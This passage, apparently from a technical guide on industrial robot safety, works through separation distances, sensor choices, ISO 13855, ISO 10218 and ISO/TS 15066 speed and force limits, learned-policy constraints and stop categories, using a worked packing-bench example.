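| Sensor | Typical rating | What triggers it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light curtain | PL e (type 4) or PL c (type 2) | Something interrupts a beam | Blind to anyone already past it |
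| Laser scanner | PL d | An object in a flat plane | Blind above and below the plane |
| Radar | PL d | Movement in a volume | Coarse position; a motionless person is harder to detect |
| 3D time-of-flight camera | PL c | An object in a volume | Limited range; difficult surfaces and light |
| Ultrasonic sensor | PL d for some short-range models | An echo from a nearby object | Short range; soft clothing returns a weak echo |

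The protective stop requires PL d by default, so a scanner or radar can trigger it, but a PL c camera can't on its own. The camera could still trigger an earlier slowdown, as long as no certified distance depends on it. Buyers of 3D ultrasonic sensors, a newer product type, should ask for the certificate itself, because a sensor "designed for PL d" may not be certified to that level.

Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, report that certified real-time tracking of people has started to reach the market since a technical specification for stereo-vision devices appeared in 2022. Mantis Robotics' *MR-1 Robot Arm Now Certified to ISO 10218 and ISO 13849* (2026) announces an arm with built-in range sensing and safety functions certified to PL d by SGS Fimko. The arm can move at up to 10 m/s, but the announcement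 omits the detection range and response time needed to calculate a separation distance.

### Deriving the protective separation distance

The protective separation distance is the shortest distance to a person at which the robot can still stop before contact. It applies to every moving part, as *Safe physical HRI* (2019) points out, so the part nearest the person may be the robot's elbow or the end of an object in its gripper.

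Suppose a person and the arm are heading straight for each other when the person crosses the edge of the scanner's field. For the reaction time $T_r$, nothing changes, and the arm continues at its full speed $v_r$. For the stopping time $T_s$, the arm brakes. If it brakes evenly, its average speed is half of $v_r$. The person walks at speed $v_h$ throughout. Together they use up this much distance:

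$$v_h\,(T_r + T_s) \;+\; v_r\,T_r \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,T_s$$

Two additions remain. The intrusion allowance $C$ covers how far a person can get into the field before the sensor reacts, and $Z$ covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The full sum is

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + \tfrac{1}{2}\,v_r\,T_s + C + Z$$

For the packing bench, $v_h$ is 1.6 m/s and $T_r$ is 0.15 s. The arm stops from 1.5 m/s in 0.35 s, a deceleration of about 4.3 m/s². At the same deceleration, it stops from 0.25 m/s in 0.06 s.

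| Part of the sum | At 1.5 m/s | At 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks during reaction and stopping | 0.800 m | 0.336 m |
| Arm moves during reaction | 0.225 m | 0.038 m |
| Arm moves while braking | 0.263 m | 0.008 m |
| Intrusion allowance | 1.080 m | 1.080 m |
| Position uncertainties | 0.120 m | 0.120 m |
| **Protective separation distance** | **2.49 m** | **1.58 m** |

The intrusion allowance is the largest entry at either speed because a scanner near the floor detects legs, and a person's outstretched hand can be more than a metre ahead of their shins. Cutting the arm's speed to a sixth therefore shortens the separation distance by only 0.91 m. A better sensor would shorten it more. Parma and colleagues use a minimum distance of 0.25 m with camera tracking of 18 body points, and *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes methods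 that let a robot keep working with a person about 0.2 m away. Both figures assume continuous measurement of the person's body, so they don't apply to a bench with a leg-height scanner.

The 2.49 m is measured from the arm's nearest moving part at the moment of detection. A floor scanner with a fixed field can't track that part, so the engineer can measure from the limit of the arm's reach instead. If the arm physically can't go beyond that limit, the sum can omit the arm's movement, which leaves 0.80 + 1.08 + 0.12 = 2.00 m. Using the full 2.49 m from that limit would also be safe, but the zone would be larger than necessary. The calculations below use the full sum, which suits a system that compares the person's position with the arm's.

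### Checking the terms against the standards

Two standards cover this calculation. ISO 13855, revised in November 2024, covers the placement of safeguards on any machine (ISO, 2024). The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 has a binding annex on the separation distance (ISO, 2025). The terms in the sum above come from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for people and robots sharing a workspace. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 makes the content of that specification binding.

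ISO 13855:2024 uses other symbols for the same ideas. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the basic formula as

$$S = K \times T + D_{DS} + Z$$

where $K$ is the person's approach speed, $T$ the whole time from detection to standstill, $D_{DS}$ the reaching distance (formerly the intrusion distance), and $Z$ the supplement for effects such as measurement error and weakening brakes. $K$ is 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm and 1.6 m/s for walking. If the distance comes out above 500 mm with the higher value, the engineer may recalculate with 1.6 m/s but can't go below 500 mm. At 2.0 m/s the packing arm needs far more than 500 mm, so 1.6 m/s is the right constant.

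For a hazard that itself moves, the 2024 edition adds a term that Pilz writes as

$$S_M = v_0\,T - \tfrac{d}{2}\,t_m^2 + \tfrac{a}{2}\,t_{SRP/CS}^2$$

with $v_0$ the starting speed, $d$ the deceleration, $t_m$ the braking time, $a$ the possible acceleration and $t_{SRP/CS}$ the response time of the safety control system. For the packing arm without acceleration, this gives 0.75 − 0.26 = 0.49 m, the same as the two arm-movement rows in the table. The standards agree on that part.

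They may differ on the intrusion allowance. The 1.08 m comes from the 2010 edition of ISO 13855, which sets the allowance for a horizontal field at 1200 mm minus 0.4 times the field's height above the floor. For a scanner plane at 300 mm, that is 1080 mm. In *New guidelines for safer sensor positioning* (Controls, Drives & Automation, 2025), Markus Erdorf of the sensor maker Leuze explains that the new edition replaces this calculation with flat values.

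ISO 10218-2:2025 cites the 2010 edition by date, so a builder who follows the robot standard can justify 1.08 m. Erdorf nevertheless advises using the new requirements at once because they are the state of the art. A prudent builder would calculate with both editions and keep the larger result. The old formula can give at most 1.20 m, which would add only 12 cm at the packing bench.

The walking speed in ISO 13855 applies only to people aged 14 and over and does not account for running, jumping or falling. Someone running at 3 m/s covers 1.5 m in the half-second before the arm stops, 70 cm more than the calculation allows for. If people run in the aisle, the engineer should calculate with a higher speed or put up a barrier.

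### Dividing the distance into two zones

A warning zone lets the bench slow the arm as someone approaches, so the arm stops only when a person comes within 1.58 m. Without this zone, the bench could stop the arm whenever anyone comes within 2.49 m, but in a busy aisle the arm would be stopped for much of the day.

The warning zone has to start at 2.77 m so that the arm has slowed from 1.5 to 0.25 m/s by the time the gap reaches 1.58 m. Slowing takes 0.15 s of reaction and 0.29 s of braking, during which the person walks 0.71 m and the arm can travel 0.48 m towards them. The required distance is therefore 1.58 + 0.71 + 0.48 = 2.77 m. If the warning zone started at 2.49 m, the arm would still be moving faster at 1.58 m than the 0.25 m/s on which the stop zone is based.

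The reduced speed also has to be a certified limit, because 1.58 m would be too short if a software clamp failed.

With a sensor that reports the person's distance continuously, the safety controller can calculate a speed limit instead of using two steps. Parma and colleagues give the conventional formula, which is the same sum solved for the robot's speed. In the symbols used here, with $d_0$ the current distance and $a_s$ the robot's deceleration, it is

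$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s\,(d_0 - C - Z)} \;-\; a_s T_r \;-\; v_h$$

A person 2.0 m from the packing arm would limit it to 0.89 m/s, and at 1.44 m the arm would have to stop. This method can make a robot slow when people are always nearby. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, a robot arm limited in this way averaged 15% of its planned speed.

The choice of zones therefore depends on who walks past the robot. A larger protective field lets the robot run faster without braking harder, but more people who are only passing by will enter the field and stop the robot. Bajrami and colleagues recorded people around two working robot cells with a depth camera over several shifts, then replayed the recorded paths against different field sizes to count the stops each would have caused. The method reduced the safety distance in one cell from 1.744 m to 1.435 m, and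 productivity across the two cells rose by 9% on average.

The camera never controls the robot. A safety engineer reviews the proposed field and validates it like any other, so a camera error leads to a poor proposal but doesn't change the certified protection. The method can't relax the formula, since a smaller field always needs a matching limit on speed. Non-disclosure agreements keep most of the data private, and two cells are a small sample. The first set of zones tends to stay in place for years. The study found no test customers beyond its two partners, and even they were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed acceptance.

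### What a delay costs

Every moment between a person's arrival and the start of braking adds distance at the combined speed of the person and the arm:

$$\Delta S = (v_h + v_r)\,\Delta t$$

At full speed, each extra tenth of a second of delay adds 31 cm to the separation distance. If the bench's detection takes 0.4 s longer because a camera system processes its images slowly, the distance grows by (1.6 + 1.5) × 0.4 = 1.24 m, from 2.49 m to 3.73 m. With the robot moving at 0.25 m/s, the same delay adds 0.74 m, most of which is the distance the person walks during the delay.

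Four tenths of a second is also the time between runs of the network in the OpenVLA-OFT robot described earlier. If the stop had to wait for such a policy to process the next image, that wait alone could use up the extra 1.24 m. A scanner wired directly to the safety controller avoids this wait.

Scanner settings can also add delay. A technician who wants fewer false stops from dust might set the scanner to confirm an object over several more scans before reporting it. If each scan takes 40 ms, five extra scans add 0.2 s, and the zone must extend another 62 cm at full speed. A wireless link between the scanner and the robot adds further worst-case delay, including the time a watchdog waits before treating the connection as lost.

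### What changes with a learned controller

With a programmed arm, the engineer can run the program and measure how fast the tool moves near the aisle. A path that always runs parallel to the aisle would also justify a shorter distance. ISO 13855:2024 has an equation for a known direction of approach, which treats the person's and the arm's movements as two sides of a triangle. (The German edition misprinted the equation, and DIN (2025) corrected it in October 2025.) If the arm moved at right angles to the approaching person, the 0.80 m of walking and 0.49 m of arm movement would combine to 0.94 m instead of 1.29 m.

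That reduction in separation distance isn't available for a robot driven by a learned policy, because the calculation has to assume the worst case, in which the arm is moving straight at the person at the highest speed the certified limits allow.

The arm's measured speed isn't enough to set the separation distance either, because the policy may accelerate the arm during the reaction time. Suppose the arm is moving at 0.25 m/s with no certified speed limit when someone enters the zone, and the policy commands an acceleration of 5 m/s². After 0.15 s the arm has reached 1.0 m/s, and it then needs 0.23 s to stop. The required distance is 2.02 m instead of 1.58 m. The acceleration term in Pilz's formula covers only part of this increase, since it leaves out the arm's extra speed when braking begins. A certified limit at 0.25 m/s is a simpler solution, because the safety controller starts to stop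 the arm as soon as it exceeds the limit.

Defining a zone only in a prompt or on the planner's map does not enforce it. An engineer might tell the LLM planner never to move the arm over the aisle and mark the aisle as off limits on its map. Even if the planner always follows this instruction, the lower-level policy can still swing the elbow over the aisle while reaching for a box. The map may also be out of date, as in the example of the warehouse robot and the pallet.

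If the planner's forbidden area extends about 10 cm beyond the certified keep-out volume, the arm will reach the certified boundary less often and so stop less often. The engineer should generate both zones from the same drawing, so that one edit updates both when the bench changes.

A robot may depend on a trained model to stop. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) placed a light curtain across the open side of a cell of about 3 m by 1.5 m, where a Unitree G1 humanoid moved small cubes between two workstations. When a person or the robot breaks the curtain, a safety controller sends a stop command by radio. The robot then relies on its own uncertified control policy to come to a balanced standstill. The curtain and the safety controller have known failure rates, but the stopping time in the separation formula has no certified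 upper bound. The robot also has an obstacle stop based on its own lidar (laser distance sensor), but Ding and colleagues exclude it from the safety case because nobody has established its reliability.

A curtain like this one also needs a limit on how close the robot can get to it. Otherwise, a walking robot could be standing right behind the curtain when a hand comes through, with no room to stop. An engineer copying the cell would need a physical or certified boundary that keeps the robot far enough from the curtain to stop in time.

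### Zones that move with the robot

If the packing arm stands on a driverless platform, the hazard zone travels with it. Suppose the platform drives at 1.0 m/s, reacts in 0.15 s and needs another 1.0 s to stop, and the other allowances stay the same. In the worst case, the arm reaches forward at 1.5 m/s while the platform drives:

$$S = \underbrace{1.6 \times 1.15}_{\text{person}} + \underbrace{0.15 + 0.50}_{\text{platform}} + \underbrace{0.49}_{\text{arm}} + \underbrace{1.20}_{C+Z} = 4.18\ \text{m}$$

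Most of the increase over the fixed bench comes from the platform's long braking time, during which the person keeps walking. A certified function that holds the arm still while the platform drives would reduce the distance to 3.69 m.

A field of that size would stop the robot in most aisles. Vehicle scanners therefore store several fields, and the safety controller selects a longer one at higher speed and a differently shaped one in a curve. The selection has to use certified measurements of wheel speed and steering. If it relied on the planner's signal that the robot was about to slow down, the scanner could switch to the short field before the robot had slowed down.

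Nelson Shea notes that manufacturers have to explain how a robot arm's speed limit can apply when its whole base is moving. If the platform drives at 1 m/s, an arm limited to 0.25 m/s relative to the platform can move at 1.25 m/s relative to a person standing on the floor when both motions are in the same direction. ISO 13855:2024 now includes a calculation for mobile machines when the direction from which people will approach is unknown. ISO 10218-2 does not cover the driving itself, and driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

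### Typical errors

Objects placed after the zones are set can easily create blind spots. A stack of cartons between the scanner and the aisle hides anyone behind it, so the scanner may first detect a person at 1 m instead of 2.49 m. A second scanner at the opposite corner covers many of these blind spots. The bench layout should also mark where nobody may leave pallets.

A light curtain cannot detect someone who has walked through it and is standing beside the arm, because they no longer interrupt a beam. ISO 13855 therefore requires protection against a restart wherever a whole person fits inside the safeguarded space. One solution is a reset button that nobody can reach from inside; another is a second sensor that monitors the interior. The 2024 edition requires a calculation of how far someone could stretch towards the button, to check that it is out of reach.

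People can reach over a low scanner plane, and over, through or under a vertical curtain. Leaving the intrusion allowance out of the packing bench calculation gives 1.41 m, which looks plausible but is more than a metre short. The 2024 edition also tightened the rules for multi-beam light grids. Erdorf reports that the lowest beam may now be at most 200 mm above the floor, down from 300 mm, and that neighbouring beams may be at most 400 mm apart. Because the top beam is still at 900 mm, a grid now needs at least three beams.

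The separation distance for a sensor that monitors a volume needs its own allowance because, as DGUV points out, part or all of an object may have to enter a 3D detection zone before the sensor detects it reliably. ISO 13855 refers to product standards for light curtains, scanners and vision devices, but its list of safeguards doesn't name radar or ultrasonic sensors. An engineer using radar or ultrasonic sensors depends heavily on the supplier's figures for detection distance and response time, and should refuse a sensor that comes without them.

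Carried objects extend the robot's reach. If the packing arm picks up a 60 cm mailing tube by one end, the hazard zone can grow by 60 cm, but the safety controller still calculates the robot's position as if the gripper were empty. The zones should be large enough for the longest item the arm could pick up. With a learned policy, that includes objects unrelated to the task, such as a broom left against the bench. Keeping such objects out of reach is easier than enlarging the zones.

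Stopping times measured without a load make the separation distance too short. If the arm stops in 0.35 s when empty but takes 0.45 s with a 3 kg item, the person walks another 16 cm and the arm moves another 7.5 cm, so the zone is nearly 24 cm too small. Pilz's rule is to use the highest of ten measurements, and these need to be made with the heaviest load and at the longest reach.

Stopping distance and stopping time should come from the same measured stop, at the speed that the certified limit permits. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a separation distance of 0.236 m for a UR10e robot arm, before adding the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty in the person's position. The example uses a tool speed of 5 m/s, a stopping time of 100 ms and a stopping distance of 50 mm. These values are inconsistent, because a robot that brakes at a constant rate from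 5 m/s in 100 ms travels 250 mm, which would raise the result to 0.44 m.

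## Limiting speed, force and reach

The zones at the packing bench protect people only if a sensor detects them in time. Limits on speed, force and reach apply even when no sensor has detected anyone, and they restrict how hard the arm can hit someone.

### Limits in the drives and the safety controller

Many motor drives have built-in safety functions, defined in IEC 61800-5-2, that can limit a single joint's speed, torque or range of angles. The safety controller combines the readings from all the joints and adds limits on the tool. In most robots, exceeding such a limit stops the arm, so each limit needs a software clamp set slightly below it, as with the 250 mm/s limit described earlier.

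| Limit | What it prevents | What it costs the packing task |
|---|---|---|
| Joint range | The arm turning towards the aisle | Some boxes are out of reach, or need an awkward posture |
| Joint speed | One joint whipping round | Slower changes of posture |
| Tool speed | Hard impacts with the gripper or its load | A 1.2 m move takes 4.8 s at 0.25 m/s instead of 0.8 s at 1.5 m/s |
| Joint torque | Hard, sustained pressing | Less payload and slower acceleration |
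| Power | Pushing hard while moving fast | Slower lifting of heavy items |
| Tool position | Reaching over the aisle or up to head height | The top shelf is unusable |
| Tool orientation | A blade or nozzle pointing at someone | The arm can't lay a bottle on its side |

A limit on tool speed doesn't cover the rest of the arm. An arm with an extra joint can hold its gripper almost still while its elbow swings into a worker, so the elbow needs its own speed limit.

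The force that a joint's torque limit allows depends on how far from the joint the contact occurs. Pressing with 140 N at 0.8 m from the joint takes 112 N m, on top of the torque that carries the arm's weight. At 0.2 m, where two links might close on a hand, the same 112 N m produces 560 N. The engineer can set the limit for the closest point where someone could be trapped, or cover the gap between the links. If the controller's payload setting is for an empty gripper when the gripper holds 3 kg, its force estimate is also wrong by about 29 N.

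Power is force multiplied by speed. An 80 W cap limits force to 80 N at 1 m/s but allows 800 N at 0.1 m/s, so a power cap can't replace a force limit.

Position and orientation limits are especially useful with a learned policy, which might reach for anything in the scene. Restricting the gripper to within 30° of straight down would normally keep a cutter from pointing at the aisle. But the safety controller measures only the gripper's orientation, so if the policy has picked up the cutter sideways, the cutter could point at the aisle while the gripper is within its limit.

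### Designing for permitted contact

ISO 10218 allows a worker to reach into a carton while the robot arm is moving if any contact stays within set limits on force and pressure, an approach called power and force limiting. The standard distinguishes transient contact, a brief bump from which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot clamps the body part against something. The limits depend on the body region and are based on the onset of pain. The force limit for transient contact is generally twice the limit for quasi-static contact.

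These limits come from ISO/TS 15066. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO 10218-2:2025 includes them unchanged in Annex M. ISO's table of contents marks that annex as informative, while IDEC lists the annex on default performance levels as normative. A builder may therefore use different contact limits, but would need good evidence for them.

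To turn a force limit into a speed limit, the specification models the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the tissue. On impact, the tissue compresses until both masses move at the same speed, and the force peaks at that moment. Conservation of momentum gives the shared speed. The kinetic energy that has disappeared from the motion is then stored in the spring:

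$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k}, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

Here $m_R$ and $m_H$ are the effective masses of the robot and the body part, $k$ is the tissue's stiffness, and $v$ is their relative speed before contact. Solving for the speed at which the force just reaches its limit gives

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

*Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) describes the specification's assumption that the collision is fully inelastic, meaning the two bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that the formula doesn't need this assumption, because what happens after the force peaks can't change the peak.

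The specification estimates the robot's effective mass as half its moving mass plus the load. For the packing arm, that is 20/2 + 3 = 13 kg. The body masses are also effective values. A forearm weighs about 1.4 kg but counts as 2 kg because part of the upper arm moves with it. A thigh counts as 75 kg because a standing person can't pull the leg away.

| Contact with the packing arm | Transient force limit | Body mass | Stiffness | Permitted speed |
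|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 280 N | 40 kg | 25 N/mm | 0.57 m/s |
| Back | 420 N | 40 kg | 35 N/mm | 0.72 m/s |
| Hand, free to move | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 75 N/mm | 1.35 m/s |

In *ISO/TS 15066*, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) quote the specification's values for the hand and back. The chest values are those in common use, and a builder should confirm them in Annex M before setting a limit. The chest has the lowest speed in the table, 0.57 m/s, so that limit applies wherever the arm could hit someone's trunk. The hand limit of 1.35 m/s would be usable only if a screen kept every other part of the body out of reach.

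These limits don't suit the aisle because $v$ is a relative speed. According to the model, someone who walks into a stationary arm at 1.6 m/s would experience about 790 N at the chest. Contact limits can protect a worker standing at the bench, but passers-by still need the scanner.

ISO/TS 15066 doesn't allow a robot to hit a person's head or neck at any speed, according to slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute that has measured pain thresholds for the standards. The specification's limits passed into ISO 10218 unchanged, so the rule should still apply. A height limit on the tool helps, but a worker who bends over a carton puts their head well within the arm's working area. The arm therefore has to be stationary whenever a head could be in its path.

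### Clamping, sharp edges and heavy robots

The permitted speed of 1.35 m/s for the hand assumes that the hand can move away. If the gripper pins the hand against the bench, the hand's effective mass is in practice infinite. The combined mass $\mu$ then rises from 0.57 kg to the robot's full 13 kg, and the permitted speed falls to 0.28 m/s. Zanella and colleagues recommend this calculation for trapped body parts, which the specification's formula doesn't treat separately. If the robot arm is still pressing after half a second, the lower clamping limit of 140 N applies.

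ISO/TS 15066 is ambiguous about short clamping contacts, such as when a robot hits a trapped hand and immediately backs off. Kirschner and colleagues point out that the specification defines transient contact partly by whether the body part can recoil and partly by how long the contact lasts. An assessor who considers only the duration could approve a speed of 1.35 m/s where 0.28 m/s is appropriate.

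Even a cautiously calculated speed limit can allow too much force. Kirschner and colleagues drove four commercial robots against a force-measuring device that represented a trapped hand, at speeds meant to keep the force to 280 N. A Techman TM5 with an estimated effective mass of 11.35 kg reached 427 N at 0.28 m/s. For the back, the model mostly overestimated the force and would have slowed the robots unnecessarily.

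A better estimate of the robot's mass didn't solve the problem. An arm's effective mass depends on its posture and the direction of impact, but the rule of taking half the moving mass accounts for neither. For a Franka arm, the rule gives 5.54 kg and a calculation from the arm's dynamics gives 2.9 kg. The lower figure allowed a test speed of 0.55 m/s instead of 0.40 m/s, and the measured force rose to 413 N. A builder should therefore use the formula to choose a first test speed and then measure the force. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that measurements for three contact points and two body parts take 5.2 hours. With a learned policy, the measurements also have to cover the worst postures within the certified limits.

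Small contact areas need a lower force limit. In *Human-Robot Collaboration*, Behrens and Pliske (2019) describe how the permitted force grows in proportion to the contact area, up to a ceiling. ISO/TS 15066 limits clamping pressure at the breastbone to 120 N/cm², which doubles to 240 N/cm² for a transient contact. If a rigid edge of the gripper touches the chest over 0.5 cm², the force may not exceed 120 N, and the packing arm's permitted speed drops from 0.57 to 0.24 m/s. Padding that spreads the contact over 1.2 cm² brings the force limit back up to the 280 N ceiling. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area doubles the permitted speed, but this holds only below the ceiling.

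The model covers only blunt contact. Kirschner and colleagues note that the specification calls for avoiding sharp contact in all cases. Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* reports that Nelson Shea asked at a 2016 conference whether a force-limited robot handling a knife would be an acceptable application. At the packing bench it wouldn't be, because a blade cuts even at low speed. The formula also omits heat, so a hot item needs a guard or a gripper that shields it.

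The formula is also weak for heavy robots. Suppose a 100 kg wheeled humanoid drives into someone's free hand with its whole mass. The formula permits 1.32 m/s, almost the same as for the 13 kg arm, because the combined mass depends mostly on the light hand. At that speed the robot carries about 88 J of kinetic energy, but the hand's tissue absorbs only 0.5 J. The robot keeps moving with the rest and can knock the person over or pin them against a wall. The chest limit of 0.33 m/s is more sensible for such a robot. The formula doesn't cover the robot falling on someone.

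### How good the pain limits are

Zanella and colleagues trace the body-region limits to earlier German recommendations and to a University of Mainz study that applied slow, sustained pressure at 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults. The stiffness values have a weaker basis. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that these values came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on people. Their force curves also show that tissue starts soft and then stiffens, which a single spring constant can't reproduce.

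Behrens and Pliske measured impact limits by striking volunteers in sleep masks and headphones with a weighted pendulum, a little faster each time, until they said "stop" at the first slight pain. For blunt impacts to the back of the hand, the limits were 250 N and 320 N for the two hands, close to the specification's 280 N. At the breastbone, the limit was only 110 N. People tolerated 1.2 times as much force there in an impact as in clamping, so the usual factor of two looks too high for the chest.

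With a force limit of 110 N and the old stiffness value, the packing arm's permitted speed at the chest would fall from 0.57 to 0.22 m/s. The lower figure is rough because Behrens and Zimmermann warn that combining new force limits with old stiffness values gives incorrect results. DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* reports that the standards committees have the new measurements and will take them into account in the next revision. A builder planning for several years of use should check whether the bench would still be worth running at about 0.2 m/s.

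Contact within the limits can still be painful. Both the specification and the new study set them at the third quartile of the measured pain thresholds, so three quarters of the volunteers felt pain at or below the limit. At the breastbone, half of the volunteers felt pain by 68 N, and the most sensitive person felt it at 15 N.

Kirschner and colleagues object that pain thresholds don't reflect the potential for injury, which a risk assessment has to rate. This is a fair criticism of using the thresholds to compare hazards. They are more defensible as upper limits on force in blunt contact, since Behrens and Pliske found that the forces causing pain were well below those that can cause severe injury.

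None of this evidence covers children, because the volunteers were adults. A small child's head may also be at the height of an adult's chest, so an arm set to 0.57 m/s for contact with the chest could hit a child in the head, where no impact is acceptable. An arm on a bench in a shop would therefore need to stop before contact.

### Learned policies under fixed limits

A policy learns the speed of its demonstrations along with the movements. Suppose an operator recorded packing demonstrations at 1.0 m/s, and the speed limit for the tool at the bench is later set to 0.25 m/s. The policy issues ten small displacements at 30 Hz, which should carry the gripper 33 cm to a roll of tape, and then a command to close it. If software clips each displacement to the permitted speed, the gripper travels only 8 cm and closes 25 cm short of the tape.

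If a policy outputs absolute positions, its targets run ahead of the slowed arm. When the worker leaves and the speed limit rises again, the arm rushes to catch up. The software should discard old targets before it raises the limit.

Clipping each axis separately can also change the arm's direction. If the policy commands 0.6 m/s forwards and 0.2 m/s sideways and the software caps each axis at 0.25 m/s, the arm moves at 39° from straight ahead instead of 18°. Scaling both components by the same factor keeps the direction, but the arm still arrives late.

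Stretching the whole sequence in time, including the gripper command, avoids the early grasp. The ten steps then take 1.33 s instead of 0.33 s, and the robot acts on old images for four times as long unless the policy runs again partway through. Some tasks, such as shaking an item out of a bag, can't be done slowly. A policy that takes joint speeds or its own past actions as inputs may also perform worse, because its training data included no such slow motion. The cleanest remedy is to record the demonstrations with the certified limits already active, which is much easier at the start of a project than after thousands of recordings have been made without them.

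Tasks that need force conflict with the limits more directly. Pressing down a stiff carton lid might take 180 N, which is above the clamping limit for a hand. Even a permitted press of 60 N would trip a collision detector set to 50 N and stop the arm each time. Raising the threshold for the whole task would remove the protection, because pressing on a lid and pressing on a hand resting on it can give the same force reading. At the packing bench, a small guarded press could close the lids while the arm only places the boxes.

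Applying contact limits all the time is also inefficient. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* notes that most methods assume contact is always possible, which slows the robot even when people are far away. Some researchers therefore have the robot switch between contact limits and distance-based protection. A learned policy must then work at two speeds, so its training data should include both. A safety filter that adjusts each command to the situation can disturb the policy less than a fixed bound does, but the certified limit is still needed as a backup.

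### Robots with only firmware limits

Many laboratories train policies on small robot arms built from inexpensive servos, which are motors with a position sensor and control electronics in one housing. Each servo's firmware typically stores a maximum torque and a range of permitted angles. The computer that runs the policy can often change these limits over the same cable that carries the motion commands.

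Limits stored in a servo's settings prevent many broken gearboxes and some bruises, but they have no performance level and usually no second channel to catch a faulty sensor. A replacement servo may arrive with factory defaults, or a calibration script may widen the joint range and crash before restoring it. Either fault may go unnoticed until the arm moves somewhere it shouldn't.

A lighter arm may give better protection. An arm with an effective mass of 0.5 kg that hits a trapped hand at 1 m/s produces about 190 N in the spring model, below the 280 N limit. The 13 kg packing arm would produce almost 990 N at the same speed. Low mass doesn't protect the eyes, though, and researchers often sit with their faces level with a desktop arm. They need to stay out of its reach while the policy runs, or put a clear screen between themselves and the arm.

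Larger research robots have no such margin. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that builders can apply the industrial standard's safety principles to robots outside its scope. Sárosi's *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. If a humanoid has only firmware limits, the laboratory should decide where people may stand based on the highest speed and torque the motors can deliver, rather than the firmware limits.

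Mechanical end stops and a current-limited power supply add limits that the policy's computer can't change. An emergency stop should cut motor power through its own circuit. But many low-cost arms have no brakes, so when the power goes off, they drop along with whatever they are holding.

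## Bringing the robot to a safe state

When a person enters a zone or the arm exceeds a limit, the safety controller commands a stop. The packing arm comes to a standstill with its brakes on. Other robots need a different kind of stop, because the motors that can hurt someone may also be holding up a load or the robot itself.

### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

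- A category 0 stop cuts the motors' power immediately. Brakes, friction and gravity determine where the robot ends up.
- A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the motors slow the robot, then cuts it at standstill.
- A category 2 stop slows the robot in the same way but leaves the power on afterwards, so the motors can hold their position.

These numbers are unrelated to the circuit Categories B to 4 in ISO 13849-1. An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1.

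Drives usually cut the power with a function called safe torque off. It blocks the switching signals to the drive's transistors, so the motor can't produce torque even though the drive is still connected to the supply. Safe torque off doesn't brake the motor, so a spinning motor coasts and a raised arm sinks until its brakes close. If the brakes take 0.1 s to close, a freely falling load drops 5 cm and reaches 1 m/s, which is enough to trap a hand against a carton.

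The packing arm could use category 1 for its emergency stop and category 2 whenever someone walks past, since closing the brakes dozens of times an hour would wear them out. During a category 2 stop, the policy may keep issuing commands to motors that still have power, so a certified function has to check that the joints stay still, and cut the power if one moves. This is the monitored standstill that ISO 10218 requires. The Robot Report, a trade publication, notes that the 2025 US edition uses this term in place of "safety-rated monitored stop".

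| Robot | Category 0 | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | Sags until the brakes close | Suits emergency stops | Suits frequent stops for passers-by |
| Mobile base | Coasts, or locks its wheels and may tip | Suits most stops | Suits short waits |
| Arm holding a load | May drop the load | Works if the gripper holds without power | Keeps its grip, with the load in the air |
| Legged robot | Falls | Works only if the robot first reaches a pose it can hold without power | Stands for as long as its balance controller works |

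A mobile base can also brake too hard. Its rear wheels start to lift when the deceleration exceeds

$$a_{\text{tip}} = g\,\frac{b}{h}$$

where $b$ is the horizontal distance from the front wheels to the centre of mass and $h$ is the height of the centre of mass. For a base with a raised arm, $b$ might be 0.3 m and $h$ 0.9 m, which gives 3.3 m/s². Locked wheels on dry concrete can brake at about 6 m/s². The platform in the earlier example, which takes a full second to stop from 1.0 m/s, stays well below the limit.

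Stopping a robot while it is holding a load can leave the task in a worse state than finishing it or never starting. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends that automation teams define approved exit states for actions that a robot may have to abandon halfway. For most items at the packing bench, the exit state can be "hold still and keep the grip". This requires a gripper that stays closed without power, such as one with spring-loaded fingers. A vacuum gripper needs a valve that traps the vacuum, and even then a leak limits how long it can hold the item.

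### Why a power cut makes a legged robot dangerous

Cutting the power is the usual safe state because a machine without energy can't move. A standing humanoid has stored energy from its height, and only its motors keep that energy from turning into motion. Digit 5, a humanoid that Agility Robotics announced in September 2026, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall. Treated as a uniform rod that tips over from its feet, a robot of this size would release

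$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\,m g L = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 129 \times 9.81 \times 1.81 \approx 1.1\ \text{kJ}$$

and its head would reach the floor at

$$v = \sqrt{3gL} \approx 7.3\ \text{m/s}.$$

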